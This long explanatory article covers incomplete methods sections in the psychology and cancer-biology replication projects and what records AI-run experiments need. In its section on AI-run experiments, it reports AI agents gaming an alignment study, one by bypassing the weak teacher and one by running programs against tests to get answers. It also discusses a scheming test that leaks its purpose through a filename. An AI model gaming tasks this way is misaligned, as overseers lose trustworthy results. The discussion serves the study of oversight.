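# Incomplete methods in published experiments: what the replication projects in psychology and cancer biology found, and what AI-run experiments must record

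## What makes the description of an experiment complete enough?

In principle, other scientists can repeat a published experiment by following the paper's methods section. To do so, they need the protocol, which is the step-by-step procedure with the quantities, materials and settings. A methods section is usually much shorter than the protocol behind it, but few experiments are ever repeated, so the missing details mostly go unnoticed. They became hard to ignore in the 2010s, when large teams began repeating many published experiments and had to reconstruct the protocols from the methods sections.

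### Three projects that repeated published experiments

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports on the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which started in November 2011. The project's 270 contributors picked articles from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals and set out to repeat one key result from each, by default from the article's last experiment.

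In the Many Labs studies, many teams repeated the same short list of experiments. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the first of these studies. The researchers called for collaborators in February 2013, then tested 13 psychological effects on 36 separate samples of participants, using one standard session that ran in a web browser.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020. Errington, Denis and colleagues chose 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012 (*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). They used the Registered Report format, in which reviewers accept the protocol and analysis plan before anyone collects data.

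### The vocabulary of doing it again

Errington and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, robustness and replicability. One of the Many Labs experiments is simple enough to illustrate all three. Participants imagine that they have a ticket to see their favourite football team play on a freezing day, and rate from 1 to 9 how likely they are to go. In the original study, people who imagined having paid for the ticket gave marginally higher ratings than people who imagined getting it free.

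That finding is reproducible if someone who repeats the original analysis on the original ratings gets the same difference. It is robust if the difference remains after a reasonable change of analysis on the same ratings, such as comparing medians instead of means. It is replicable if new participants who go through the same or a similar procedure also show the difference.

Other writers use the words differently. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, called the terminology "nonstandard and unsettled across the sciences". For example, the "reproducibility" in the psychology project's name means getting a finding again with new data, which Errington and colleagues call replicability. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, quoted in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), a different team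 tests reproducibility if it uses the same setup and replicability if it uses a different one. The FABRIC researchers found that their own work fell between the two, because they ran other people's original code on different machines.

Rerunning a computational experiment means executing the original code with the original settings. Reimplementing it means writing new code from the written description, without using the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) counts both as tests of reproducibility, provided the data stay the same.

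Benureau and Rougier (2017), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, use a program of about ten lines to show how much the two differ. The program simulates a random walk that starts at 0 and adds or subtracts 1 at random ten times. The computer generates its random numbers from a formula, so a starting number called the seed determines the whole sequence.

With seed 1, the program's walk ends at −2 under Python 3.2 and at 0 under Python 3.3, because Python's developers changed the random number generator between those versions. A rerun therefore needs the code, the seed and the exact version of Python.

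Anyone reimplementing the program has only prose to work from, and Benureau and Rougier wrote two sentences that an article might plausibly contain. The sentences name the generator (the Mersenne Twister, a standard one) and the seed, and explain that the sign of a random number between −1 and +1 decides each step. Despite looking complete, they omit the starting value, whether that value counts as the first element of the walk, and what to do if the random number is exactly 0. The last omission is harmless because a 0 has no real chance of coming up. The choice of software does matter, because Python and NumPy, a numerical library widely used in science, both have a Mersenne Twister but produce different sequences from the same seed.

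Releasing the code helps a great deal, but some details can still be missing. *ReproBridge* (2026), which describes a system for packaging machine-learning studies so that others can run them, observes that people who repeat such studies often have to recover details that neither the paper nor the released code states.

### Enough for what?

Whether a description is complete enough depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Someone who wants to attempt the experiment needs the protocol. Someone who already has a new result and wants to know whether it agrees with the old one needs the original sample size, the averages and how widely the measurements varied. Someone who only wants to judge whether the experiment supports the published claim needs to know what the experimenters compared with what, what else could have produced the outcome, and what they tried and dropped.

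Goodman and colleagues drew a roughly similar distinction between methods, results and inferential reproducibility. *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), Scientifically Sound's summary of their paper, suggests that inferential reproducibility is by far the hardest to establish and perhaps the most important, because scientists can agree on the findings and still draw different conclusions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the distinction to machine learning, where results reproducibility means that reimplementing a method gives statistically similar values, and inferential reproducibility means that varying the experimental setup leads to similar conclusions.

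A description can let readers reproduce a result exactly but give them little help in checking the claim based on it. With seed 439, under Python 3.3 to 3.6, Benureau and Rougier's random walk program takes ten steps upward in a row. If an author published the code, the seed and the Python version with the claim that such walks drift upward, anyone could rerun the program and get the same ten numbers, but the claim would still be false. To find that out, a reader would need to know what happens with other seeds, or at least how the author chose 439.

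A paper can also report enough for a reader to weigh its results but too little for a laboratory to repeat the experiment. One paper in the cancer biology project tested the drug doxorubicin, alone and with a peptide that helps it penetrate tumours, in mice with prostate tumours. It reported sample sizes, variability and statistical tests, but Errington and colleagues could not find a detailed protocol for making the peptide or for generating and harvesting the tumours. Where a paper's only evidence is one representative image, a laboratory could follow every step and still have no published number to compare with its own. The data for calculating effect sizes were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193 experiments.

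Rerunning an experiment requires every setting but not the reasons for it, because a computer will execute a badly chosen value as readily as a good one. A reader who wants to judge the experiment can do without much of this detail and mainly needs the reasons. Benureau and Rougier note that source code reflects its author's decisions but not why the author made them. They recommend comments that record whether a parameter came from optimisation, experimental data or an educated guess.

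Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, argue that no replication with new data can be exact, because the time of day, the climate and the people will always differ. They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, so that a match raises confidence in the claim and a mismatch lowers it. On that view, a description is complete enough when it covers the conditions that matter to the claim. Time of day probably doesn't matter for a claim about personality and parenting, but it could be critical for one about the body's daily rhythms.

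Nosek and Errington acknowledge that people will disagree about which conditions matter, and therefore about which studies count as replications. They think researchers copy procedures closely mainly because existing theories are too vague to identify which details could safely change. If they are right, researchers in younger fields need to record more detail.

### Omitted, ambiguous, wrong or unknown

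The simplest way a description can fall short is by omitting something. The doxorubicin paper reported a "positive area" for TUNEL staining, which marks dying cells, without explaining how it was determined. The replication team had to guess at a method. Benureau and Rougier attribute much of this to incentives, because authors want their main ideas to be easy to follow and technical details clutter the explanation. An omission is at least usually easy to notice, because whoever reaches that step finds that they don't know what to do.

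An ambiguous detail is easier to miss. Another cancer paper used knockout mice, which lack a particular gene, but several strains fitted the description. The original authors resolved the ambiguity by supplying the stock numbers. A reader who knew of only one such strain would have ordered it without realising there were others.

Whether through omission or ambiguity, a description is underspecified when it fits several different procedures and the reader has to guess which one the authors used. Kohler and colleagues gave AI systems the data and methods descriptions from published social science papers but withheld the code, so the systems had to guess at missing details. One paper lacked an explanation of how its dataset coded political parties. One system took 100 to mean the Democrats, while another correctly took 200. Replication teams usually ask the original authors for the missing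 detail, called a clarification, but this works only if the authors answer and still know it.

Sometimes the description is wrong. When explaining why reproduced numbers differed from published ones, Kohler and colleagues had to allow for papers that contradict their own code as well as papers that describe it incompletely. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) also reports authors' code that diverged from the written description. Such errors may be the hardest problem for a careful reader, because no gap prompts a question and following the text faithfully means carrying out a different procedure from the original. The way to catch them is to compare the text with the code or whatever else the authors saved.

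Finally, the author may not know about a detail that decides the outcome. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who shared the 1936 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Loewi showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a substance that slows the heart, which suggested that nerves send their signals chemically. Attempts to repeat the experiment, including Loewi's own, then failed. Researchers learned much later that Loewi had originally used winter frogs, while the failed attempts had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond far less to the substance.

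No clarification could have fixed this at the time, because Loewi didn't know that the season mattered. (Tacit knowledge, the know-how that experimenters use without writing it down, raises a related problem.) Authors can allow for unknown conditions by saving more than seems relevant. A dated notebook lets a later reader notice the season even if the experimenter never thought about it. Benureau and Rougier offer a similar rule of thumb for software, which is to include more information than necessary rather than too little.

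### When an AI runs the experiment

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In an AI-run experiment, an agent designs or carries out the experiment and usually also produces the write-up, the prose report of what happened. The record is everything else saved from the work, such as the code, settings, data, outputs and logs.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI-run experiments in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace, a shared forum, storage for their code and a server that scored their ideas. The agents studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. They proposed ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the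 results themselves. A few months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised and tested fixes for faults such as deception and sycophancy.

Some entries in the Anthropic study show why a successful rerun is not enough. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick the most common answer. On a coding task, the strong model was meant to predict whether a program was right, but an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the answer. A rerun of either entry should give much the same score, but that score would not measure learning from a weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, which required looking at the methods as well as the scores.

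In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. People rely heavily on the process when judging human colleagues' work, and they often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. Carlsmith expects such evidence to be harder to get for an AI, so evaluators would have to rely more on the research itself. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating experimental work, because it looks like normal science, which humanity has a good track record of evaluating.

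A good part of that track record, however, comes from scientists being able to repeat each other's work. The Open Science Collaboration begins its paper with the principle that claims should become more credible because their evidence can be replicated, not because of the status or authority of whoever made them. People who would rather check an AI's alignment research than trust the AI are applying the same principle to an author whose honesty is in question. If they cannot repeat the experiment, they have to trust the AI's account of it.

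Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are less hopeful than Carlsmith, even about agents that don't intend any sabotage. They argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some mistakes will be unlike human ones. In their example, an agent builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file scheming_test.py, so the model can tell from the file name that it is being tested for scheming. A write-up might report good behaviour on the test, and a rerun might well confirm it. Only someone who looked through the record would see that the result may mean very little.

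In most fields, later work would eventually expose such a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can wait for that, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system first. They also warn that agents with the same weights and training will tend to produce correlated research. This seems to apply to repeated experiments too. If a second copy of the same model reimplements an experiment from an ambiguous write-up, it may well make the same guess as the first, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the guess was right.

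## Why did the cancer biology project complete only 50 of 193 experiments?

In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, 143 of the 193 experiments never produced a usable result. Errington and colleagues counted how many experiments remained at each stage and found that more than half of the losses occurred while the team was still drafting protocols and emailing the original authors.

| Stage | Experiments left | Lost since the previous stage |
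|---|---|---|
| Chosen, from 53 papers | 193 | |
| Kept after exchanges with the original authors | 110 | 83 |
| Submitted for peer review, in 32 Registered Reports | 97 | 13 |
| Accepted, in 29 Registered Reports | 87 | 10 |
| Started in a laboratory | 76 | 11 |
| Completed, from 23 papers | 50 | 26 |

Incomplete methods sections contributed to the early losses, as did missing materials, unresponsive authors and a shortage of money. Incomplete methods are a weaker explanation for the failure to complete 37 experiments after reviewers had accepted detailed protocols for them.

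### Choosing the papers

The Center for Open Science and Science Exchange ran the project. The Center is a nonprofit that the psychologist Brian Nosek co-founded. Science Exchange, which the cancer biologist Elizabeth Iorns set up, is a company through which customers hire laboratories. *The Cancer Test* (Kaiser, 2015) reports that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation provided $1.3 million, or $26,000 for each of the 50 papers in the original plan.

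Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014) explained how they picked those papers in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*. For each year from 2010 to 2012, they took the 400 most cited cancer papers in each of two databases, 1,383 papers in all. They scored each paper on its citations and online attention. They then worked down each year's list from the highest score until they had 50 papers, skipping clinical trials, reviews, sequencing studies and anything that needed samples, techniques or equipment that would be hard to get.

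Three of the 50 papers first selected soon proved unworkable, one because its authors never sent a mouse strain that the experiments depended on. The team replaced those three, bringing the project's total to 53 papers, but stopped replacing papers once it became clear that such problems were common. The team picked between 1 and 11 experiments from each paper, giving priority to those that supported the main conclusions.

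The team probably made the project easier by leaving out experiments with unusual samples or techniques from the start. Kane and Kimmelman (2021) point out in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* that these would have been harder to repeat.

Glenn Begley, who sat on the project's advisory board until 2014, objected to the choice of papers. He had co-written a much-cited commentary reporting that the drug company Amgen could reproduce only 6 of 53 cancer papers. He told Kaiser that some of the chosen papers had such serious flaws, including a lack of proper controls, that repeating them was "a complete waste of time". Iorns argued that the papers needed scrutiny because they were shaping the search for new cancer treatments. That is a good reason to examine them, but it doesn't fully answer Begley, because getting the same result from an experiment that lacks a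 necessary control does little to support the conclusion.

### What the papers left out

Volunteers, mostly postdoctoral researchers, drafted a protocol from each paper. The team sent the draft to the original authors with questions and requests for materials, then to the laboratories it planned to hire, and finally to reviewers at the journal *eLife*.

During this design work the team rated all 193 experiments on six points:

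- whether it could get the original data
- how the paper reported its statistics
- whether it could get the analysis code
- whether the authors offered key reagents
- how much clarification the protocol needed
- how helpful the authors were

For the 87 experiments with accepted protocols, the team also recorded whether reagents arrived, how much the protocol had to change, and how much of that change the laboratory was able to make. The team rated clarification, helpfulness and protocol changes on a graded scale, using its own judgement.

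| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

Errington and colleagues describe an example for each of three of these levels. For an experiment that needed few clarifications, the paper left out the reagents' catalogue numbers, the density of the cells at transfection (the step that puts new DNA into them), and some settings for the instrument that identified chemicals in the samples, such as the injection volume.

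One experiment that needed moderate clarification had similar gaps, and its paper also left out how much DNA or virus to give the cells. The experimenters used flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time as they pass a laser, but the paper didn't explain how they separated the cells beforehand or which readings they counted.

In the most extreme example, the experimenters injected mice with tumour cells engineered to glow when given a chemical called luciferin. The paper didn't specify how many cells to inject, in what volume or by what method. It also omitted the amount of luciferin, where to inject it, how long to wait before measuring the glow, on which days to measure it, and how to calculate the reported ratios. A laboratory that had to guess all of this would in effect be designing a new experiment.

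Large gaps did not always stop an experiment. The paper on doxorubicin and prostate tumours needed strong clarification because it was missing protocols, but it gave the strain and sex of the mice and the type and number of cells implanted. The team filled in the tumour procedures with the replicating laboratory's standard methods. They had chosen four experiments from that paper, got approval for three, and completed all three.

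The papers also lacked some of the information about results that the team needed to decide how many animals or samples to use. The team wanted each replication to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. To calculate the sample size for that, it needed to know the size of the original effect and how much the measurements varied. For 53 of the 193 experiments, the paper showed only representative images or graphs. Papers reported a statistical analysis for 78 experiments, but the team couldn't identify the test for 16 of those.

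When a paper had a graph but no numbers, the team estimated the averages and variation from the heights of the bars and error bars. When a paper had only a single image, the team treated it as the average and tried a range of assumptions about the variation. The planned animal experiments had an average of 30 animals, compared with 24 in the originals, which made them more expensive.

### What the original authors supplied

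The team asked for help filling the gaps, and the authors' helpfulness tended towards the extremes. They were extremely helpful for 51 experiments, very helpful for 28, moderately helpful for 18, somewhat helpful for 18 and minimally helpful for 17. For the remaining 61, almost a third, they were no help or didn't reply.

One extremely helpful author contacted co-authors who had since moved to other institutions, sent detailed protocols and volunteered extra information. A moderately helpful author responded to every request, but answered one question about the protocol with "a standard procedure was used". For six papers, no author responded despite repeated requests. Some other authors questioned the value of replication and declined to take part.

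Willing authors could add much that a paper left out. For the paper that left the strain of knockout mouse ambiguous, they supplied the stock numbers, the age of the mice, details of the injections, a full staining and microscopy protocol, their raw data and the tumour cells. They also sent the rules, approved by their ethics committee, for when to put a mouse down. Those rules affected the result, although they might look administrative, because they determined how many days the original mice lived. The authors had also run a further test, which they left out of the paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

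The team had more trouble getting data than advice. Data were public for 4 of the 193 experiments, and authors shared raw data for another 31 and summaries for 27. The team got no data for the other 131. Of the 78 experiments with a reported statistical analysis, one had some public analysis code. Authors shared code for another 10 and further details for 4, and the team got neither code nor details for the remaining 63. Authors would probably have shared more code if the team had asked for it in every case.

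Some authors didn't share because they couldn't. Science News' *A massive 8-year effort finds that much cancer research can’t be replicated* mentions lost hard drives, intellectual property restrictions and data that only former graduate students had.

Errington and colleagues found only a weak tendency for the original authors to help less when an experiment needed more clarification. Across experiments, the rank correlation between the clarification needed and the help received was −0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to −0.06. (A value of −1 would mean that help always fell as requests grew, and 0 would mean no such pattern.) Across papers, the correlation was −0.24, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.03, so the paper-level data are compatible with no relationship.

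These correlations don't quite rule out workload as an explanation, because the amount of missing information is only a rough guide to the effort of finding it. An author might answer twenty questions in an afternoon from a complete notebook, but struggle with a single question if a former student had the only copy of a file. The type of experiment didn't seem to matter much. When a reviewer asked whether some techniques were worse documented than others, Errington and colleagues replied that they had found little variation in how much information was missing or how much authors helped.

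Kaiser interviewed about a quarter of the scientists who had led the original research, and many called the project a significant intrusion on their laboratory's time. They typically described 20, 30 or more emails over many months, and up to two weeks of full-time work for a graduate student. Richard Young, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the project's team that a European laboratory had already published a replication of his study, but the team wanted to go ahead anyway. Young's group spent weeks spelling out procedures before learning that the team wanted to repeat only four of the paper's 30 or so experiments.

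Iorns replied that the time authors had to spend showed how much their papers had left out. She thought researchers should publish every detail, down to the catalogue and lot numbers of reagents, either in the paper or through links to other sites. Her reply seems right about the papers in general, but in Young's case some of the work arose because the project failed to explain early on which experiments it wanted.

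Some authors also saw a conflict of interest because Iorns's own company was receiving the business. Iorns said that Science Exchange was donating its fee of roughly 5% to the project. She also said that hired laboratories were faster and cheaper than academic collaborators and had less reason to fear offending colleagues with a negative result. Others doubted that hired laboratories had the necessary skill. *eLife*'s reviewers had raised the same doubt when they assessed *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*.

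### Materials that nobody could buy

For 136 of the 193 experiments, the team needed at least one key reagent that no company or public repository supplied, so it had to ask the original authors for it. They were willing to share for 94 of these experiments but not for the other 42.

Even when the original authors agreed to share a material, the project couldn't always get it. One group of experiments came from a paper on how a stretch of RNA called PTENP1 affects a gene that suppresses tumours. The team needed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genetic material into cells, and the original authors agreed to send it. But their institution and the project first had to settle a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets the terms for passing research materials between organisations, and after more than a year they still hadn't. The team rebuilt the plasmid itself, at extra cost,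 and deposited a copy with Addgene, a repository, so that other labs wouldn't have to rebuild it. It then completed five of the six experiments that reviewers had approved for that paper.

The original paper had described how the authors made the plasmid. A laboratory can sometimes make its own version of a missing material from a good enough description, but this didn't work for every reagent. In one case, according to Science News, the original scientists refused to share mice they had bred specially for the experiment, and the team could not attempt the replication without them.

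Materials could also become unavailable over time. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on resistance to a melanoma drug for which the supplier had discontinued the antibody used in the original study. By then, even a full description of the antibody, including its catalogue number, would have been little help. The replication laboratory also couldn't get one of the planned cell lines to grow, but it switched to another and completed the experiment.

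### After the protocols passed review

The team submitted 32 Registered Reports to *eLife*, and the journal invited at least one original author to help review each of them. Reviewers rejected two reports, and the team withdrew a third after considering what the requested revisions would cost. That left 87 experiments with accepted protocols, and laboratories started 76 of them.

Only 25 of the 76 went ahead exactly as planned. The other 51, or 67%, needed changes:

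| Changes needed | Experiments started |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Few | 18 |
| Some | 12 |
| Moderate | 8 |
| Strong | 6 |
| Extreme | 7 |

Errington and colleagues state in their abstract that "just 41%" of the changes could be implemented. That figure is the share of experiments in which laboratories made all the necessary changes, 21 of 51. They made some of the changes in another 18 experiments and none in the remaining 12. Bigger changes were no less likely to be made than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.01 between the ratings of size and implementation.

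The team completed one experiment even though it needed extreme changes. The experiment tested a drug in mice with cancer, and the protocol required the cancer cells to glow at a set brightness before treatment began. When the team injected the cells on the original schedule, the mice became ill, but the team detected no glow. It then selected the brightest cells and ran a pilot study to find a schedule that worked.

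The glioblastoma experiment did not get that far. It was meant to test a claim that some cells of this brain cancer turn into blood vessel cells and help the tumour grow. The team planned to give cancer cells a gene that would let experimenters kill only the cells that had turned into blood vessel cells. At least 80% of the cells had to carry the working gene before the team would implant any in mice. The laboratory tried several times, with new cells, new plasmids and changes the original authors suggested, but never got every group of cells to 80%.

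The team stopped there and worked on other replications instead. Errington and colleagues stress that further work might have solved the problem. The claim about tumour growth remained untested, but as part of the same laboratory work the team completed a simpler experiment from that paper, on the activity of a blood vessel gene.

A detail that looked complete on paper may sometimes not have been enough to recreate the original conditions. One study exposed lung cancer cells to the drug erlotinib at a concentration of 2 micromolar for nine days, and about 0.3% of them survived. In the replication, about 6% survived at the same concentration and timing. Further tests showed that the replication's cells were less sensitive to the drug, or that its batch of the drug was weaker, so 2 micromolar was a milder treatment than in the original study. At ten times the concentration, about 1% survived.

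The team then had to choose between keeping the original concentration and raising it until the effect on the cells matched the original effect. The protocol gave the concentration correctly, but that didn't settle whether a replication should match the concentration or the effect. The team took the work no further and completed none of the eight experiments planned from that paper.

Errington and colleagues offer several explanations for such failures. The original result may have been wrong, perhaps because of some unrecognised factor. The replication laboratory may have departed from the protocol without noticing, or the protocol may have lacked a step that the original authors forgot to mention. The result may also have depended on a condition that nobody had identified. Missing information could therefore be a cause even at this stage, but only if the authors and the reviewers had all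 overlooked it.

Reviewers could also change their minds about which details mattered. For an experiment on drugs against Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the team couldn't get all the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. Reviewers of the protocol raised no concern. When the replication found no statistically significant effect, reviewers of the results attributed this to the different cell lines and asked the team to call the outcome inconclusive. The team listed the cell lines as a possible explanation but refused to call the outcome inconclusive, because nobody had tested whether the different cell lines had changed the result.

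### Money and time

The team budgeted $25,000 per paper at the start. Its average estimate rose to $35,750 by the time peer review of the protocols began, and to $42,017 by the time data collection began. The final average was $52,574. In total, the team spent $1,524,640 on experiments, not including the cost of its own staff.

Errington and colleagues also describe this final figure, $52,574, as the cost per experiment, which seems to be a slip. It is the total divided by 29, the number of papers with accepted protocols. The total divided by the 50 completed experiments is about $30,500.

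At the final cost per paper, the foundation's $1.3 million would have covered about 25 papers. The organisers began cutting the project well before they knew that cost. In December 2015, Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that they had reduced the target from 50 papers to 37 as the cost of each study approached $40,000. By the summer of 2018 the target was 18, and Kwon, in *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*, attributed the cuts since 2015 to limits on budget and resources.

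The 2015 cut removed 13 papers. At the project's average of 3.6 experiments per paper, that would be about 47 experiments, or more than half of the 83 early losses. This is a rough estimate, because the cut papers may not have been typical. Errington and colleagues confirm that they discontinued some viable experiments that were near the start of the design phase so that they could finish others that were further along.

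Delays made the shortage of money worse. The average paper took 30 weeks to go from selection to a submitted protocol and another 19 weeks to pass peer review. Laboratory work then took 90 weeks. The whole process, from selection to acceptance of the results, took 197 weeks, or nearly four years.

Better methods sections would have reduced some of these costs, because the team would have spent less time designing protocols and following up with authors. It might then have kept more experiments within the budget. Other costs came from tumours that grew differently from those in the original studies, and Errington and colleagues don't know how much of that variation was avoidable.

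A reviewer doubted that more money for replication would help much, since replications can cover only a small part of the literature. Errington and colleagues replied that few papers strongly influence later research, so even modest funding could be useful if it went to replicating those. They also consider the cost small compared with what others might spend building on an unreliable finding.

### Did missing detail stop the other 143?

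News reports often gave a simpler account of why experiments were not completed. Times Higher Education's *Trouble replicating cancer studies a ‘wake-up call’ for science* (2020) stated that most of the experiments could not be repeated because data about methods was missing, though it also mentioned materials, delays and costs. Science News gave two reasons, a lack of information about methods and a lack of materials. Chemistry World's *Replication failures cast doubt on some cancer studies* blamed some authors' lack of transparency about data, reagents and protocols.

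The people who ran the project had encouraged this emphasis. Nosek told Times Higher Education that the biggest problem was "what was available on how the research was done".

Missing detail cannot by itself explain why the team didn't complete the other experiments, because it affected all 193, including the 50 that the team completed. Something else must have determined which gaps the team could work around, and the original authors' responses are an obvious candidate. If an author replies with a protocol, a few emails can fill a gap in the methods section, but if the author doesn't reply, the gap may end the experiment.

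At least 40 of the 143 lost experiments had authors who gave some help and did not withhold a key reagent. Authors gave no help for 61 experiments and were unwilling to share a key reagent for 42, so these two problems can account for at most 103 losses, even if they never affected the same experiment. Some of the other authors may have helped too little, but the remaining losses also include experiments that ran into trouble in the laboratory or that the team dropped to save money.

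Errington and colleagues have published their ratings for every experiment, so anyone can check whether the team completed fewer of the experiments that had large gaps, unhelpful authors or missing reagents. If helpful authors made little difference to completion, that would count against the idea that unanswered questions were the main obstacle.

Such a comparison would show which problems were associated with experiments being dropped, but it could not fully separate the causes. None of the nine ratings that the paper describes records why an experiment stopped, and the paper does not break down the 83 early losses by cause. Many experiments may have stopped for more than one reason. For example, an author might have taken eight months to answer questions about an incomplete protocol, leaving the experiment in its early stages when the organisers had to cut costs. The incomplete protocol,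 the slow reply and the budget would all have contributed, and fixing any one of them might have saved the experiment.

Errington and colleagues' report on the unfinished replications gives more specific reasons why some experiments stopped in the laboratory. Cells grew under a layer of gel instead of in it, introduced genes failed to switch on, and cells meant to turn into fat cells didn't, even in the control group. Here too, the team weighed each problem against the time and money its other replications needed. They caution that stopping an experiment is not evidence for or against the original finding.

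The losses could still have affected the project's overall result. Kane and Kimmelman suspect that laboratories with more careful records, or more confidence in their findings, were more willing to cooperate. If so, the completed replications give too favourable a picture of the original papers, even though their median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments (Rodgers and Collings, 2021, *What have we learned?*). The project team found no relationship between whether authors shared materials and whether their results replicated, which Kane and Kimmelman acknowledge is evidence against their suspicion. But the team could compare only the experiments it had completed, so we don't know whether the rest would have shown the same pattern.

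## How did the psychology projects fill the gaps in published methods?

The large psychology projects dealt with incomplete methods sections much as the cancer biology team did. Before collecting data, they asked the original authors for what was missing, wrote a full protocol and had other people check it. This was easier in psychology because the missing part was often a file, such as a questionnaire or a program that displays pictures, which an author who still had it could email.

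### From paper to protocol

The coordinators of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology released articles to replication teams in small batches to limit cherry-picking while giving each team a study that suited its interests and expertise. The first teams could choose among the first 20 articles of 2008 from each of the three journals. When the remaining articles became hard to match with teams, the coordinators added another ten from one or more of the journals.

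By default, teams repeated the last experiment in an article, because the organisers suspected that the first was more often a preliminary demonstration. Of the 100 completed replications, 84 followed that rule. Each team named its key result in advance, and usually switched if the original authors preferred another. Repeating a single experiment limited the work, since the articles contained three studies on average.

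The Open Science Collaboration had each team ask the original authors for their materials and write a protocol and an analysis plan. The original authors and project members outside the team reviewed the protocol, and the team registered it publicly before running the study.

All teams used the same report template, from the Open Science Collaboration's *Reproducibility Project*. They wrote the introduction and methods before collecting data, so that others could criticise the plan while it could still change. For the materials and procedure, a team could quote the original article and state that it had followed the text precisely or list the exceptions. The template allowed the same for the analysis, with a warning that articles usually describe the analysis less well. Teams had to follow the original rules for cleaning the data and excluding participants as closely as possible, so they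 needed to know what those rules were.

The template also had a section for known differences from the original study in sample, setting, procedure and analysis. Teams had to note whether the original article or later research gave any reason to expect a difference to matter. After collecting the data, they added any departures from their own plan.

Copying the original wording keeps a replication close to the article, but it also copies any ambiguity. If a sentence fits two procedures, a team that used either one can truthfully report that it followed the sentence precisely. The project partly made up for this by requiring teams to archive their materials and data publicly, so readers can often check the questionnaire or program to see which procedure a team used.

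Sometimes the original materials were no longer available. A team at Dresden University of Technology had neither the original program nor the instructions when it repeated an experiment on how switching between tasks affects working memory. The team reprogrammed the task from the article, asked the first author about whatever remained unclear, and warned that small deviations were possible. The project still logged the collection of materials for this study as complete, so counting such entries would overstate how often teams worked with the original files.

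Of the 100 completed replications, 36% produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the original studies. The low figure set off a dispute about how faithful the replications had been.

### One script at many sites

In the Reproducibility Project, each team reconstructed a different experiment. The Many Labs organisers reconstructed each experiment and sent the result to every site, so each gap in a methods section had to be filled only once.

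| Study | Effects tested | Samples | Participants | Effects that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 (2014) | 13 | 36 | 6,344 | 10 |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | 28 | 125 | 15,305 | 15 |
| Many Labs 3 (2016) | 10 | 21 | 3,433 | 3 |

In the first study, Klein and colleagues found weak support for one further effect. They found none for the other two, which were that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative and that seeing money makes people more inclined to defend the existing social system. Some sites tested people in a laboratory and others online, some in the United States and others abroad. These differences generally did not predict how large an effect was, and they mattered much less than which effect a site was testing.

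The second study covered 36 countries and territories, and each sample completed about half of the 28 experiments. Reviewers checked the protocols in advance. For 11 of the effects, results varied between sites by more than chance would explain, but most of these were among the largest effects. Only one effect that was close to zero overall varied in this way. That counts against the idea that effects failed overall because they were strong at some sites and absent at others.

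Psychologists often recruit students who take part for course credit, and many believe that data quality changes over the semester. Many Labs 3 tested students from 20 university participant pools over a semester, along with an online sample. It found little sign that the time of semester changed the experimental effects. However, most of the ten effects did not appear in the sample as a whole, so the project had few effects that could have weakened as the semester went on.

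### What a shared script leaves open

Sites that all run the same program use the same wording, question order and response scales, apart from deliberate adaptations. If two of them get different results, the cause can't be different readings of the methods section.

But a shared script does not show that the organisers read the methods section correctly. If they guessed a missing detail wrongly, all 36 samples would go through the same wrong procedure. Even close agreement between the sites would not show that the procedure matched the original.

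Several teams can expose such a guess by designing their own replications of the same claim. A later project retested 274 claims from the social sciences, and 15 of them had replications with different protocols. If the results of such replications differ, the reason may be a choice that the original paper left open.

Translators can't settle every question by following the script. In the experiment about a ticket to a football match on a freezing day, a translator has to decide whether "football" means American football or soccer. In a country where it never freezes, someone also has to decide whether to keep the weather or replace it with something equally unpleasant. The point of the experiment is for participants to imagine the situation, and a literal translation might make that harder, even though it would follow the written procedure more closely.

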